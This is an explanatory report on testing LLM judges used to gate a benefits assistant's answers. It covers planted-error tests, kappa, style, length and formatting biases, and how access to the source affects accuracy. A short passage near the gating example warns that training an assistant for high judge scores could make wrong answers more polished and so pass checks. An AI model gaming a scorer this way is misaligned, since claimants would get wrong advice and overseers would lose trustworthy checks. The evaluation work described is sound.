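Recent judges do well on plain factual errors when they are given the source. Selvam and Ghosh had models write answers from passages that contained a planted falsehood, then had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash check the answers against the original passages. The judges flagged about 85% of the answers that repeated the false claim and 67% of those that gave both the true and the false value. When the answer gave the true value despite the altered passages, none of the 42 verdicts flagged an error. These results are much better than GPT-4-Turbo's best without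 a reference answer, although part of the gain must come from access to the original passages.

Judges still have difficulty with subtler changes. Chen and colleagues tested seven fairly small or inexpensive judges on edits that made a scientific claim go further than its evidence. At settings where the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits, they changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 56.1%. The judges did worst on removed hedges, at 21%. For the benefits assistant, removing a hedge would turn "you may be entitled to backdated payments" into "you are entitled to backdated payments", and a claimant could easily make plans based on that.

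Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, have released software that generates tests of this kind. It can rewrite an answer so that the correct verdict flips, paraphrase the answer, change its layout or length, or repeat the same input. They tried it on four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On answers rewritten to flip the verdict, the judges gave the expected verdict 63% of the time for one set of safety questions and 50% for another. On the second set, they gave the expected verdict for only 57.5% of paraphrases. These figures are weak evidence about fact-checking, because the questions concerned harmful content and each test had only about ten items. A result of five out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 24% to 76%. The software may be more useful to an agency than the published results, since it lets people accept, edit or reject each altered answer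 before the test. In one test on agent records, reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 altered records.

Even a strong judge can miss a whole class of errors that a simple program would find. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a majority vote of judges caught 87% of the errors planted in the work of medical AI agents, a rule-based checker caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% overall but accepted all 38 cases in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. The overall rate hides that failure, which is a reason to report the catch rate for each type of error.

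### Scores for coherence alone

Some researchers use judges that score coherence alone, for example to check that altering a model has not garbled its writing. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) told its judge that a completely incorrect answer "could still score 100 if it is coherent", but also defined 100 as an answer with no hallucinations. The judge therefore had to decide which instruction to follow.

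*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) removed a contradiction about factuality from its coherence prompt and rescored 960 answers. The new scores bunched at the top of the scale, so they could not show whether one group of answers was better than another. They were still highly repeatable. In 193 of 195 pairs with identical questions and answers, both copies received the same score.

In *JudgeSense* (2026), rewording the prompt changed 19 judges' coherence ratings about three times as much as their factuality ratings. More than half of the difference came from the scales, which had five marks for coherence and only two for factuality.

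An agency that plants false facts should expect a coherence score to flag the wrong copies about as often as the controls. To test whether the score measures coherence, the agency can plant contradictions, such as an earnings limit of £165 in one sentence and £150 in the next.

A score labelled "correctness" needs testing with planted errors just as much. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges, all now outdated, score answers separately for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of these scores had a correlation above 0.93. The correlation alone does not prove that the judges confused the criteria, because good models may be good at everything. Planted errors can show whether they did, because an error that changes only a fact should lower the correctness score and leave the style score unchanged.

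### Repeatability is not validity

Teams often check a judge by running it several times on the same answers. This is worthwhile, because a judge whose verdicts vary at random is a poor basis for a gate. But it tests repeatability, not validity, which is whether the score measures what the team wants it to measure. Chen and colleagues compare a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading. A judge that passes every answer is perfectly repeatable and raises no false alarms, but it never catches an error.

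Real judges can come close to this. Norman and colleagues measured how consistently 16 judges repeated their own verdicts. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, came first with 0.992 out of 1. On JudgeBench it picked the correct answer 64.5% of the time, the lowest figure of all 21 judges. This is partly because it favoured answers in one position, a habit that is easy to repeat. When the researchers showed it the same pairs of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in its preferred position about 69% of the time, whereas a judge with no preference would do so half the time.

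Using several judges does not solve the problem either, because they can agree with one another and still be inaccurate, for example when they share a bias. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, where they compared five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students and used the judges' agreement to decide which were worth an expert's time.

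### Agreement with human raters

Comparing a judge with human experts is better, but the usual measure, the percentage of answers on which they agree, is not very informative when few answers are wrong. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts read 1,161 reviews of scientific papers and found 20 that contained a made-up claim. A judge that passed every review would have caught none of them but still agreed with the experts 98% of the time. The same judge would reach 92% agreement on the benefits assistant, which gets 8% of its answers wrong.

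Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let p_o stand for the share of answers on which the two raters agree, and p_e for the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each verdict. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

For the judge that passes everything, both p_o and p_e are 0.92, so kappa is 0. Norman and colleagues found that the correction also makes a large difference for real judges. On MT-Bench, a set of answers with human preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the raters 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511.

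However, kappa does not measure how many errors the agency's scorer would catch, and no formula can estimate that precisely from only a few wrong answers. In a random sample of 200 of the assistant's answers, about 16 would be wrong. If the scorer caught eight of them, its catch rate could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. The planted-error test gives a much narrower range from the same number of answers because the team can make a wrong copy of every one.

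### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

An assistant's own mistakes may differ from the ones a team invents. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of research on error detection, warns that good results on artificial errors may not carry over to natural ones. Gharsallah and colleagues had two evaluators compare 80 machine-planted errors with errors planted by an expert, without knowing which was which, and 82.5% of the comparisons were ties. This suggests that a model can do the planting, which saves money, but it does not show that either kind of planted error resembles the mistakes an assistant makes by itself.

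Natural errors may be subtler than planted ones, which makes a high catch rate on planted errors less conclusive than a low one. If a scorer passes an answer whose only change is a plainly false deadline, it is not checking deadlines. It might still catch some natural errors, because weak answers are often incomplete or muddled as well as wrong. But that doesn't help with confident errors in well-written answers, which worry the agency most.

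Testing on natural errors alone is rarely practical because, according to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), they are infrequent, unpredictable, different for each model and expensive to label. At an error rate of 8%, the agency would have to check about 2,500 answers to find 200 wrong ones, which would take an expert more than 200 hours at five minutes each. Better models make the search longer. *OptArgus* (2026), which tested an error detector on clean, planted and natural cases, left GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the natural set because they would have made too few mistakes on its 484 problems.

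The agency can narrow the gap by planting mistakes that its assistant has already made. If complaints show that the assistant often confuses two similar benefits, the team should plant that confusion in other answers. The team can also plant the falsehood in the source passages and let the assistant write the answer, as Selvam and Ghosh did, so that the wrong sentence is at least in the assistant's own words.

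The agency should then run the scorer on whatever natural errors it has. Suppose staff have collected 30, and the correctness score that caught 65% of the planted errors catches 12 of the 30, or 40%. The interval for the natural errors, 25% to 58%, barely overlaps the interval for the planted errors, so the agency should assume that the scorer will do worse in use than the planted-error test suggested. It should also read the 18 errors the scorer missed and plant more like them in the next test.

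## Testing whether polish outweighs truth

A scorer that ranks polished wrong answers above plain right ones can make a gate worse than no gate. A planted-error test cannot detect this, because the two texts in each pair share a style. To detect it, the team has to vary both truth and style in the same test.

Polish here means anything that makes an answer look better without making it more accurate, such as extra length, a confident tone, citations or bullet points.

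### Four versions of one answer

The benefits agency can write the right and wrong answers in each pair from its planted-error test in both a plain and a polished style. The deadline for the winter heating payment is 31 January, so the plain right answer might be "You can claim until 31 January." The polished wrong answer might be "The last day to claim your winter heating payment is **31 March**. Please make sure you submit your claim on or before this date so that you do not miss out." The second sentence is courteous but adds no new fact. The agency would also write a polished right answer and a plain wrong one, making four versions in total.

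Let *a* be the score of the plain right answer, *b* the polished right one, *c* the plain wrong one and *d* the polished wrong one. Then

effect of truth = [(a − c) + (b − d)] / 2

effect of polish = [(b − a) + (d − c)] / 2.

The effect of truth minus the effect of polish equals a − d, the plain right answer's score minus the polished wrong answer's score. The plain right answer therefore scores higher exactly when truth has the larger effect.

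The table gives invented average scores, out of 100, for 100 questions with four versions each.

| | General quality score | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|
| Right, plain (a) | 78 | 88 |
| Right, polished (b) | 90 | 92 |
| Wrong, plain (c) | 72 | 45 |
| Wrong, polished (d) | 86 | 53 |
| **Effect of truth** | **5** | **41** |
| **Effect of polish** | **13** | **6** |
| **Plain right minus polished wrong** | **−8** | **35** |

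In a planted-error test, the general quality score drops by about 5 points when an answer is false but rises by 13 when it is polished, so polished wrong answers score 8 points higher than plain right ones. An error also lowers the score less in polished text (4 points) than in plain text (6 points).

The agency should calculate a − d for each question before averaging, because the scores for the four versions of an answer are paired. If those differences had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about −10 to −6. The agency should also count the questions on which the polished wrong answer scored higher. If that happened on 78 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share would be 69% to 85%. It should count ties separately, because a scorer that gives every answer 80 does not reward polish.

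Each kind of polish needs a separate test, because a judge might reward bullet points but penalise length, and the two effects would cancel out in a combined test. People also have to check that the polishing added no claims, because machine-written padding often adds them.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *RM-Bench* on nearly 40 reward models, which score text numerically and are mainly used to train chatbots. Each prompt had three correct answers and three incorrect ones. Each set included a concise answer, a detailed one, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points. In one example, a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and quantum superposition scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made it false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to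 the false sentence raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct one.

When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, one of the best reward models of the time scored the right answer higher in only 46.6% of comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. Across all combinations of style, the figure was about 70%. The prompts also covered code, mathematics and safety, so these figures reflect more than factual errors.

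### Small errors lose to length

Researchers noticed the problem soon after LLM judges came into use. For *Style Over Substance* (2023, published at a conference in 2025), Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct, some had factual errors, and some were correct but had spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Judges compared the answers in pairs, in both orders, and Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into chess-style Elo ratings. A 110-point lead means an answer should win about 65% of the time.

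GPT-4, acting as judge, rated long answers with several minor errors higher than short correct answers (1206 versus 1096). It also rated long answers with several major errors higher than long correct answers with grammatical mistakes (861 versus 771).

The ratings are enough for a four-version calculation, using length to represent polish. The table shows the effects of length and correctness in Elo points, for GPT-4 and for a group of human experts.

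| Errors in the wrong answer | GPT-4: truth | GPT-4: length | Experts: truth | Experts: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor | 88 | 407 | 45 | 153 |
| Several minor | 261 | 371 | 147 | 142 |
| Several major | 504 | 269 | 234 | 97 |

GPT-4 preferred long answers with minor errors to short correct ones, but preferred the short correct ones when the errors were major. The experts also preferred a long answer with one minor error to a short correct one, but they rated the two about equally when the long answer had several minor errors. They were much more forgiving of bad grammar than GPT-4 was. The crowd workers Wu and Aji recruited online rated long answers with major errors (1025) above short correct ones (970), so hiring untrained raters would not have solved the problem.

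The preference for longer answers was partly legitimate, because the judge was told to consider the level of detail and a 100-word answer can be more useful than a 50-word one. But the errors Wu and Aji treated as minor were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, such as advice to sleep for ten hours, and in benefits advice a wrong number may be the most expensive kind of mistake.

### What a false fact costs compared with a change of tone

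*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) measured how much different flaws lower a model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival model. For each flaw, the researchers altered all of one model's answers in the same way. The model lost 8% of its score when the wording was bland and repetitive, 63% when the answers were compressed as far as possible, and 96% when the tone was sarcastic. It lost only 13% when the researchers changed one important fact in every answer by hand, for example from "always" to "never". At those rates, a model that had won 40% of its comparisons would still win about 35% with an error in every answer, but fewer than 2% with a sarcastic tone.

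The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as the judge, and a current model would probably catch more of the false facts. It also didn't compare polished wrong answers with plain right ones. But it does show that how much a flaw affects the judge's verdict can have little to do with the harm the flaw would cause.

Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the models, the overall verdict had a correlation of 0.999 with style and 0.881 with correctness. A team that had asked only about style would have got almost the same ranking, although these correlations can't show what caused the overall verdict.

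Arena-Hard-Auto's rankings did not closely match those from tests with known answers. Among eight leading models, its correlation was 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, which both have fixed correct answers. These figures are rough because they cover only eight models. Feuer and colleagues also built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 benchmarks with known answers. In three cases, they trained a model further on examples of preferred answers. One model's judge score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its world knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The other two models changed in the same directions. Safety and instruction following mostly improved, so the higher judge scores reflected some real gains, though not in knowledge.

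### Weak content in expert language

More recent work has looked at specialist writing, which untrained readers may be able to judge only by its style. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how judges score research ideas.

The researchers took 600 ideas from conference papers and had a model rewrite each in 15 ways. Some versions only changed the style, for example by adding grand claims about the idea's importance. Others removed the substance or introduced a logical flaw. Judges then scored each version separately for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

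On average, four general-purpose judges scored the plain version of a strong idea above a hyped version of a weak one 55% of the time, but their rates varied widely. Without any background literature, Qwen3.5-4B did so 94% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did so 1% of the time. Ties count as failures, so guessing would not produce a rate of 50%, and some of the failures may come from judges that give nearly everything the same mark. One judge trained to review papers scored 0% in one setting, and its marks also barely changed with style. Ji and colleagues conclude that low sensitivity to style means little unless the judge also detects differences in substance.

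*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's marking with that of human examiners. Three models took the written exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, and each wrote a legal judgment. The official committee marked the three judgments, and GPT-4o marked them again, given the same criteria and the correct legal analysis.

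| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 out of 100 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50. The committee gave all three texts 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28. The marks for language were closer. The committee gave the texts 7, 7 and 3 out of 10, and GPT-4o gave each of them 8. Committee members said the texts had looked professional until they read them closely.

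The study cannot establish whether good legal prose misled GPT-4o, because it had no plainly written versions of the texts for comparison. GPT-4o was equally generous to Bielik's text, whose language the committee thought poor, so it may simply have been lenient about everything. With three texts and one older model as judge, the study is best read as a warning that a judge can miss fundamental errors even with the correct analysis in its prompt.

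### Length

A longer answer usually contains more information, and many rubrics reward detail, so a judge has some reason to prefer it. The preference becomes a bias when the extra words add no information.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured this with 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. A bias score of +1 means the judge always preferred the padded answer, −1 that it always preferred the original, and 0 that it had no preference. The table also gives results for formatting, where the two answers had the same content but only one used Markdown.

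| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured unpadded ones, though with 50 pairs that slight preference may be chance. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that favoured padding could detect missing content.

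The judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for length bias and eight other biases. It also tested eight typed decision models, which cost far less and return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Every typed decision model was biased in at least three of twelve tests, and the LLM judges of 2026 were less biased overall. However, the prompt told all the judges to ignore length, and a gate's prompt may tell them to consider it.

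A team can correct for length after judging. AlpacaEval, a public ranking of models, estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) uses a simpler rule, in which an answer beyond a certain length must win by an extra level of preference to count as equal. Such rules suit rankings better than gates, because a claimant with an unusual case may need a long answer, and a penalty would make the gate more likely to block it.

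A judge can also be biased against detailed answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared legal answers with official reference answers, some of which were very short, and tended to mark down answers that were more specific than the reference. An agency that writes one-line reference answers could therefore penalise its most helpful replies.

### Confident tone and citations

Judge models learn from text and ratings that favour polite, complete and confident answers, the kind AI assistants usually give. A hesitant or irritable answer departs from that style, whether or not it is true.

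An unusual tone can greatly reduce a model's accuracy in choosing the better answer. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Both answers in these pairs reached the correct result, and the worse one was only less clear, so the model never preferred a false answer. But an agency that wants a cheap scorer for every answer might well choose a model of this kind, and its gate could then reject a correct answer because of its tone.

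In *Style over Substance*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues found a related preference in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. When judging group conversations, both models preferred assistant-style lines to natural dialogue, and their agreement with human raters was close to chance (kappa between 0.11 and 0.17). The task is far from benefits advice, but the result shows that the preference for an assistant's style persists in models newer than those of 2024.

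There is less evidence on the effect of confidence alone. The judges that Chen and colleagues tested mostly kept their verdict when an edit removed a hedge, so answers often lose no points for unjustified certainty. To find out whether such certainty raises scores, the agency can make the polished versions sound more certain and leave everything else unchanged.

A citation may lend an answer authority or make a careful judge suspicious, so Lukassen and colleagues added invented books, web addresses and quotations to both the better and the worse answer. They mention earlier research in which fake references swayed both LLM judges and people. The agency doesn't need to rely on the judge's impression of citations, since a program can check whether a cited page exists and whether a quoted sentence appears on it.

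### Formatting

Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred Markdown to plain prose with the same content. Two people judged 30 of the pairs to test whether Markdown was simply easier to read. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, and the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is wide, though two readers are too few for a precise comparison.

Formatting has the most influence when two answers have identical content, because nothing else separates them. A judge that prefers bullet points in that case might still reject a bulleted answer that gives a false deadline. Only a test that compares correct and incorrect answers can show whether it would, and RM-Bench is the main such test that also varies formatting.

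*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) tests preferences for formatting and correctness separately. Its judges first choose between a correct answer with a bullet point and the same answer without one, then between a correct answer and a false one. The preference for the bullet point depended on the length of the text attached to it, so a result from one-line answers may not hold for whole paragraphs.

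Formatting bias is the easiest to remove because the software can strip headings, bold type and bullet points from the judge's copy of an answer without changing the claimant's copy. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict helped less, lowering the bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The judge's own or familiar text

Many teams use the same model to write answers and to judge them. DeShong and colleagues recount that early research found that judges recognise and favour their own text, and that later work linked this preference to how familiar the text is. If familiarity is the cause, a judge might also favour text from a different model that writes in a similar way, and switching to another company's judge would not fully solve the problem.

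It is uncertain how strongly judges favor answers from their own model family. Soumik compared answers by Gemini and Claude and found that the judges' preferences did not consistently follow their own family. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because one model's answers may be better. The agency can avoid this difficulty with a four-version test in which the judge's own model and an unrelated model each reword the same right and wrong answers. The test then treats the choice of rewording model as the difference in polish.

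### Asking about truth separately

To test a remedy, Wu and Aji also asked GPT-4 about accuracy, helpfulness and language in three separate queries. On accuracy alone, short correct answers scored 1158 and long answers with several minor errors scored 993, so the order reversed. By the same four-version calculation, the effect of truth barely changed, from 261 points to 254, while the effect of length fell from 371 to 89. GPT-4 could already detect many of the errors, but length had outweighed them in the single verdict.

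Using a separate query for each criterion may matter, because in the study by Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, most of the judges' scores for different criteria rose and fell together. An agency can check whether its own "correctness" score is separate from its other scores by running the four-version test on that score alone.

Telling a judge to watch out for style is less reliable. In the study of research ideas, strong ideas written plainly won 55% of the time, and this rose to only 57% when the judge was told to consider the influence of style. When a large model described each idea's style to the judge, the share rose to 85%, but the judge's scores also varied much more with style. A small model trained to describe style raised the share to 90% without that side effect, though it may do less well on kinds of polish missing from its training data.

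Some judges resist polish fairly well. LLMBar is a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer is often more attractive. Mukherjee and Sitaram found in *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) that 50 openly available judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time. On Soumik's sample of 200 pairs, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 83.5% of the time, and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 74% to 87%. The two samples may differ in difficulty, but the choice of judge clearly matters a lot.

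Judges also do well when they only have to decide whether an answer is accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale classified answers correctly 96.5% of the time on average, and the worst was correct 92.7% of the time. Ambiguous answers were the exception, and changing only the model changed 36.5% of the verdicts on them.

### When polish wins

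Polish outweighs an error when it raises the score more than the error lowers it, usually because the error barely affects the score. A judge that cannot check a deadline can score only the writing, and a judge that could check it may still do the same if its rubric rewards detail and tone. Wu and Aji's ratings show that polish is more likely to outweigh small errors than large ones.

Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant cues mainly reversed verdicts that the typed decision models had been unsure about. Even strong judges are often unsure when two answers are similar. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare answers written by the same model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of these difficult cases. Having the judge write its own rubric first reduced the inconsistency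 by about 16%. People were inconsistent too, so the answers may have been hard to rank.

Most of these studies asked judges to choose between two answers, whereas a gate usually scores one answer at a time. A judge that sees only one answer has less opportunity to use bullet points as a tiebreaker, so the published biases may overstate the problem for a gate. Style can still affect separate scores, since the reward models in RM-Bench and the judges of research ideas scored each text on its own and still responded to style.

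Whether a gate does harm also depends on which answers are polished in practice. Suppose the general quality score from the first table has a threshold of 80, and these shares of the four versions pass:

- 40% of plain right answers;
- 90% of polished right answers;
- 15% of plain wrong answers;
- 77% of polished wrong answers.

If half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are polished, the gate catches 54% of the wrong answers and blocks 35% of the right ones. This lowers the error rate but wastes many right answers. But the assistant may quote the guidance briefly when it finds the right page and write smooth, general prose when it does not. If 90% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones are polished, the gate catches 29% of the wrong answers and blocks 50% of the right ones. The answers that reach claimants are then wrong more often than they would be without a gate.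 Training or selecting the assistant for high scores could produce the same pattern.

The agency can compare the natural errors its staff have already collected with a random sample of right answers. If the wrong answers are longer, more confident or more heavily formatted, even a moderate effect of polish on the score is a reason to keep the score out of the gate.

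## Choosing what the judge is shown

Polish affects a score most when the judge has nothing to check the facts against. The team chooses what goes into the judge's prompt, which can include the question, the source (the pages the assistant used to write its answer), a reference answer, or a record of which guidance is still in force. Any of these can help the judge find errors, but some can also mislead it.

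### Errors that the answer alone cannot reveal

RAGTruth is a collection of answers from retrieval-augmented assistants in which people have marked the errors. In one case, the question was how much homeowners typically pay to build an extra storey. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

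In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, of the company Hosho, showed a judge this answer three times without the passages, and it found no error. When they added the passages, the judge flagged the answer and pointed to the price range.

A better judge would have had the same problem. Suppose the assistant gives this reply twice, once when the passages contain a price and once when they do not. The reply is wrong the first time and right the second, but a judge that sees only the reply has no basis for treating the two cases differently. It raises a false alarm if it flags both and misses an error if it passes both.

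For a claim about the world, such as a deadline, the judge can rely on its training, which may be incomplete or out of date. The judge may also share the answering model's mistakes, since language models train on much of the same text. If both models learned a false deadline of 31 March for the winter heating payment, the judge will probably accept it.

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a test at the National University of Singapore in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then checked that feedback. Most models almost always agreed with the feedback, whether or not it was correct. A model's place in public rankings did not predict how well it checked feedback.

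A panel of judges may share mistakes too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a typed decision model was confident but wrong. In 73 of them, the median verdict of three LLM judges was wrong in the same way. On a set of health answers, three LLM judges repeated 55.8% of another decision model's errors, about twice the 27.5% expected if the mistakes were independent. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

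Showing the question to a judge that has no source can lead it to flag more correct answers. On HaluEval, a set of correct and made-up answers to factual questions, the judge used by Kumar and colleagues flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. The judge may have produced its own answer and treated that as the right one, but this explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording. A gate still has to include the question, because an answer can be true without answering it.

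### What the source adds

Kumar and colleagues tested how the source document affects a judge's accuracy, using 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a dataset in which people have labelled whether a document supports each claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged every claim with and without the document. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of wrong claims flagged and the share of correct claims left alone, and chance is 0.5.

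The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, yet their results differed by at most 0.022 when neither was shown the document. An agency with a fixed budget should therefore pay to get the right pages into the prompt before it pays for a more expensive judge.

The comparison somewhat favours showing the judge the document, because the labels record groundedness, which a judge can hardly assess without it. The gain also varied with the material. On summaries of long documents, seeing the source raised accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and on translations out of English it made the judge worse at finding errors.

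The judge does not need every page in full. In a test on 166 RAGTruth answers, the three source sentences nearest to each claim made up 11% of the source text. A judge that saw only those sentences found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% for a judge that saw the whole source. It made 3.73 false complaints per error-free answer, up from 3.36 with the whole source. When the researchers removed those sentences and kept the rest, false complaints nearly tripled.

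Giving the judge the wrong source does more harm than adding irrelevant documents to the right one. In another RAGTruth test, a judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the right source, and 20.9 with a source of similar length that belonged to another question. When ten irrelevant documents were added to the right source, the share of errors found fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

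The easiest improvement was to number the source sentences and require the judge to cite one for each complaint. This cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer, and the judge missed hardly any more errors. Asking the judge to restate the source in its own words before judging worked less well and lowered accuracy on one set of summaries from 0.700 to 0.665.

Even 2.88 false complaints per error-free answer is far too many for a gate that blocks an answer on any complaint. The researchers pooled complaints from three runs of the judge, which raises the count. An agency should still ask the judge for a verdict on each claim and measure the false alarm rate of the final decision.

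Kumar and colleagues also tried a small entailment model as the checker instead of a large language model. It estimates whether one statement follows from another, and they combined its results into a graph linking claims to evidence. On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph found 92.7% of the marked errors and the LLM judge found 91.5%, while the graph raised about a quarter fewer false alarms. But it treated paraphrases as unsupported. On HaluEval's summaries, it flagged 96% of the wrong ones and 92% of the correct ones, which makes it useless there. The next section discusses detectors of this kind.

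### How far to trust the Hosho study

Kumar and colleagues based their predictions on cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. They wrote down 83 testable predictions before running the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met the criterion they had set, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions from the theory failed. They recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot check when they wrote them.

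The failures weaken the theory more than the measurements. The difference between judging with and without the source held across several collections and judges, and the LLM-AggreFact result rests on existing human labels. The RAGTruth results on shortened sources are weaker because another language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error, and no person checked its decisions. Each of those tests also used only one judge model.

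### Revising answers on a judge's advice

Some gates send a rejected answer back to the assistant to be revised, along with the judge's criticisms. Revision can make the answer worse if the judge was not shown the source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on tasks where a program could score the revised answers. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers correct after one revision, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

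| Feedback before the revision | Following instructions | Factual questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original answers, no revision) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Complaints from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Exact verdict from a checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

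In the instruction-following task, the model responded to the uninformed judge's complaints by fixing 90 unmet requirements and breaking 331 that it had already met. When told to revise without being given any complaints, it fixed 98 and broke 56. Repeating the process on a smaller set lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

This judge received none of the instructions, which would be unusual in practice. In a follow-up, the judge received the user's request without the detailed requirements, as might happen if those were in a separate system prompt. The share still fell by 8 percentage points.

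The factual questions are closer to the benefits assistant's situation, because the judge saw the question and lacked only the source. Revising in response to the judge's complaints lowered accuracy by about 4 points, but telling the model to revise without them lowered it by 3, so the complaints may have done little harm. The source mattered much more when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, with accuracy falling by 7 points without it and rising by 16 with it. An agency that wants automatic revision should supply the source and test whether revised answers are right more often than the originals.

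### When the source does not contain the answer

A judge can have the right documents and still be unable to check a claim. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested this with 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Many asked for a count, median or trend across published studies. The researchers computed the right answers from 45,441 device records, so they did not need human graders.

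Six systems answered the questions, and judges marked the 4,530 answers under three conditions. The judges saw either the reference answer, the passages and query logs the system had used, or only the question and answer.

| Judge and what it saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, reference answer | 99.9% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved material | 91.1% | 33.2% |
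| Claude Opus 5.5, question and answer only | 88.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, reference answer | 89.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, retrieved material | 69.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, question and answer only | 54.3% | 41.1% |

The retrieved material barely helped Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest judge in the test, because eight passages cannot confirm a median that depends on hundreds of papers. The small Qwen3-14B improved more but was still a poor judge. Without a reference answer, it gave the top rank to the worst system, a model that had retrieved nothing and was right only 4.2% of the time.

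One system could also query a database. When the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, saw only the question and the system's answer, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers. Showing it the queries and their results reduced this to 26.0%, partly because it caught mistakes such as computing a mean instead of a median. Showing it the reference answer reduced the rate to 0.8%.

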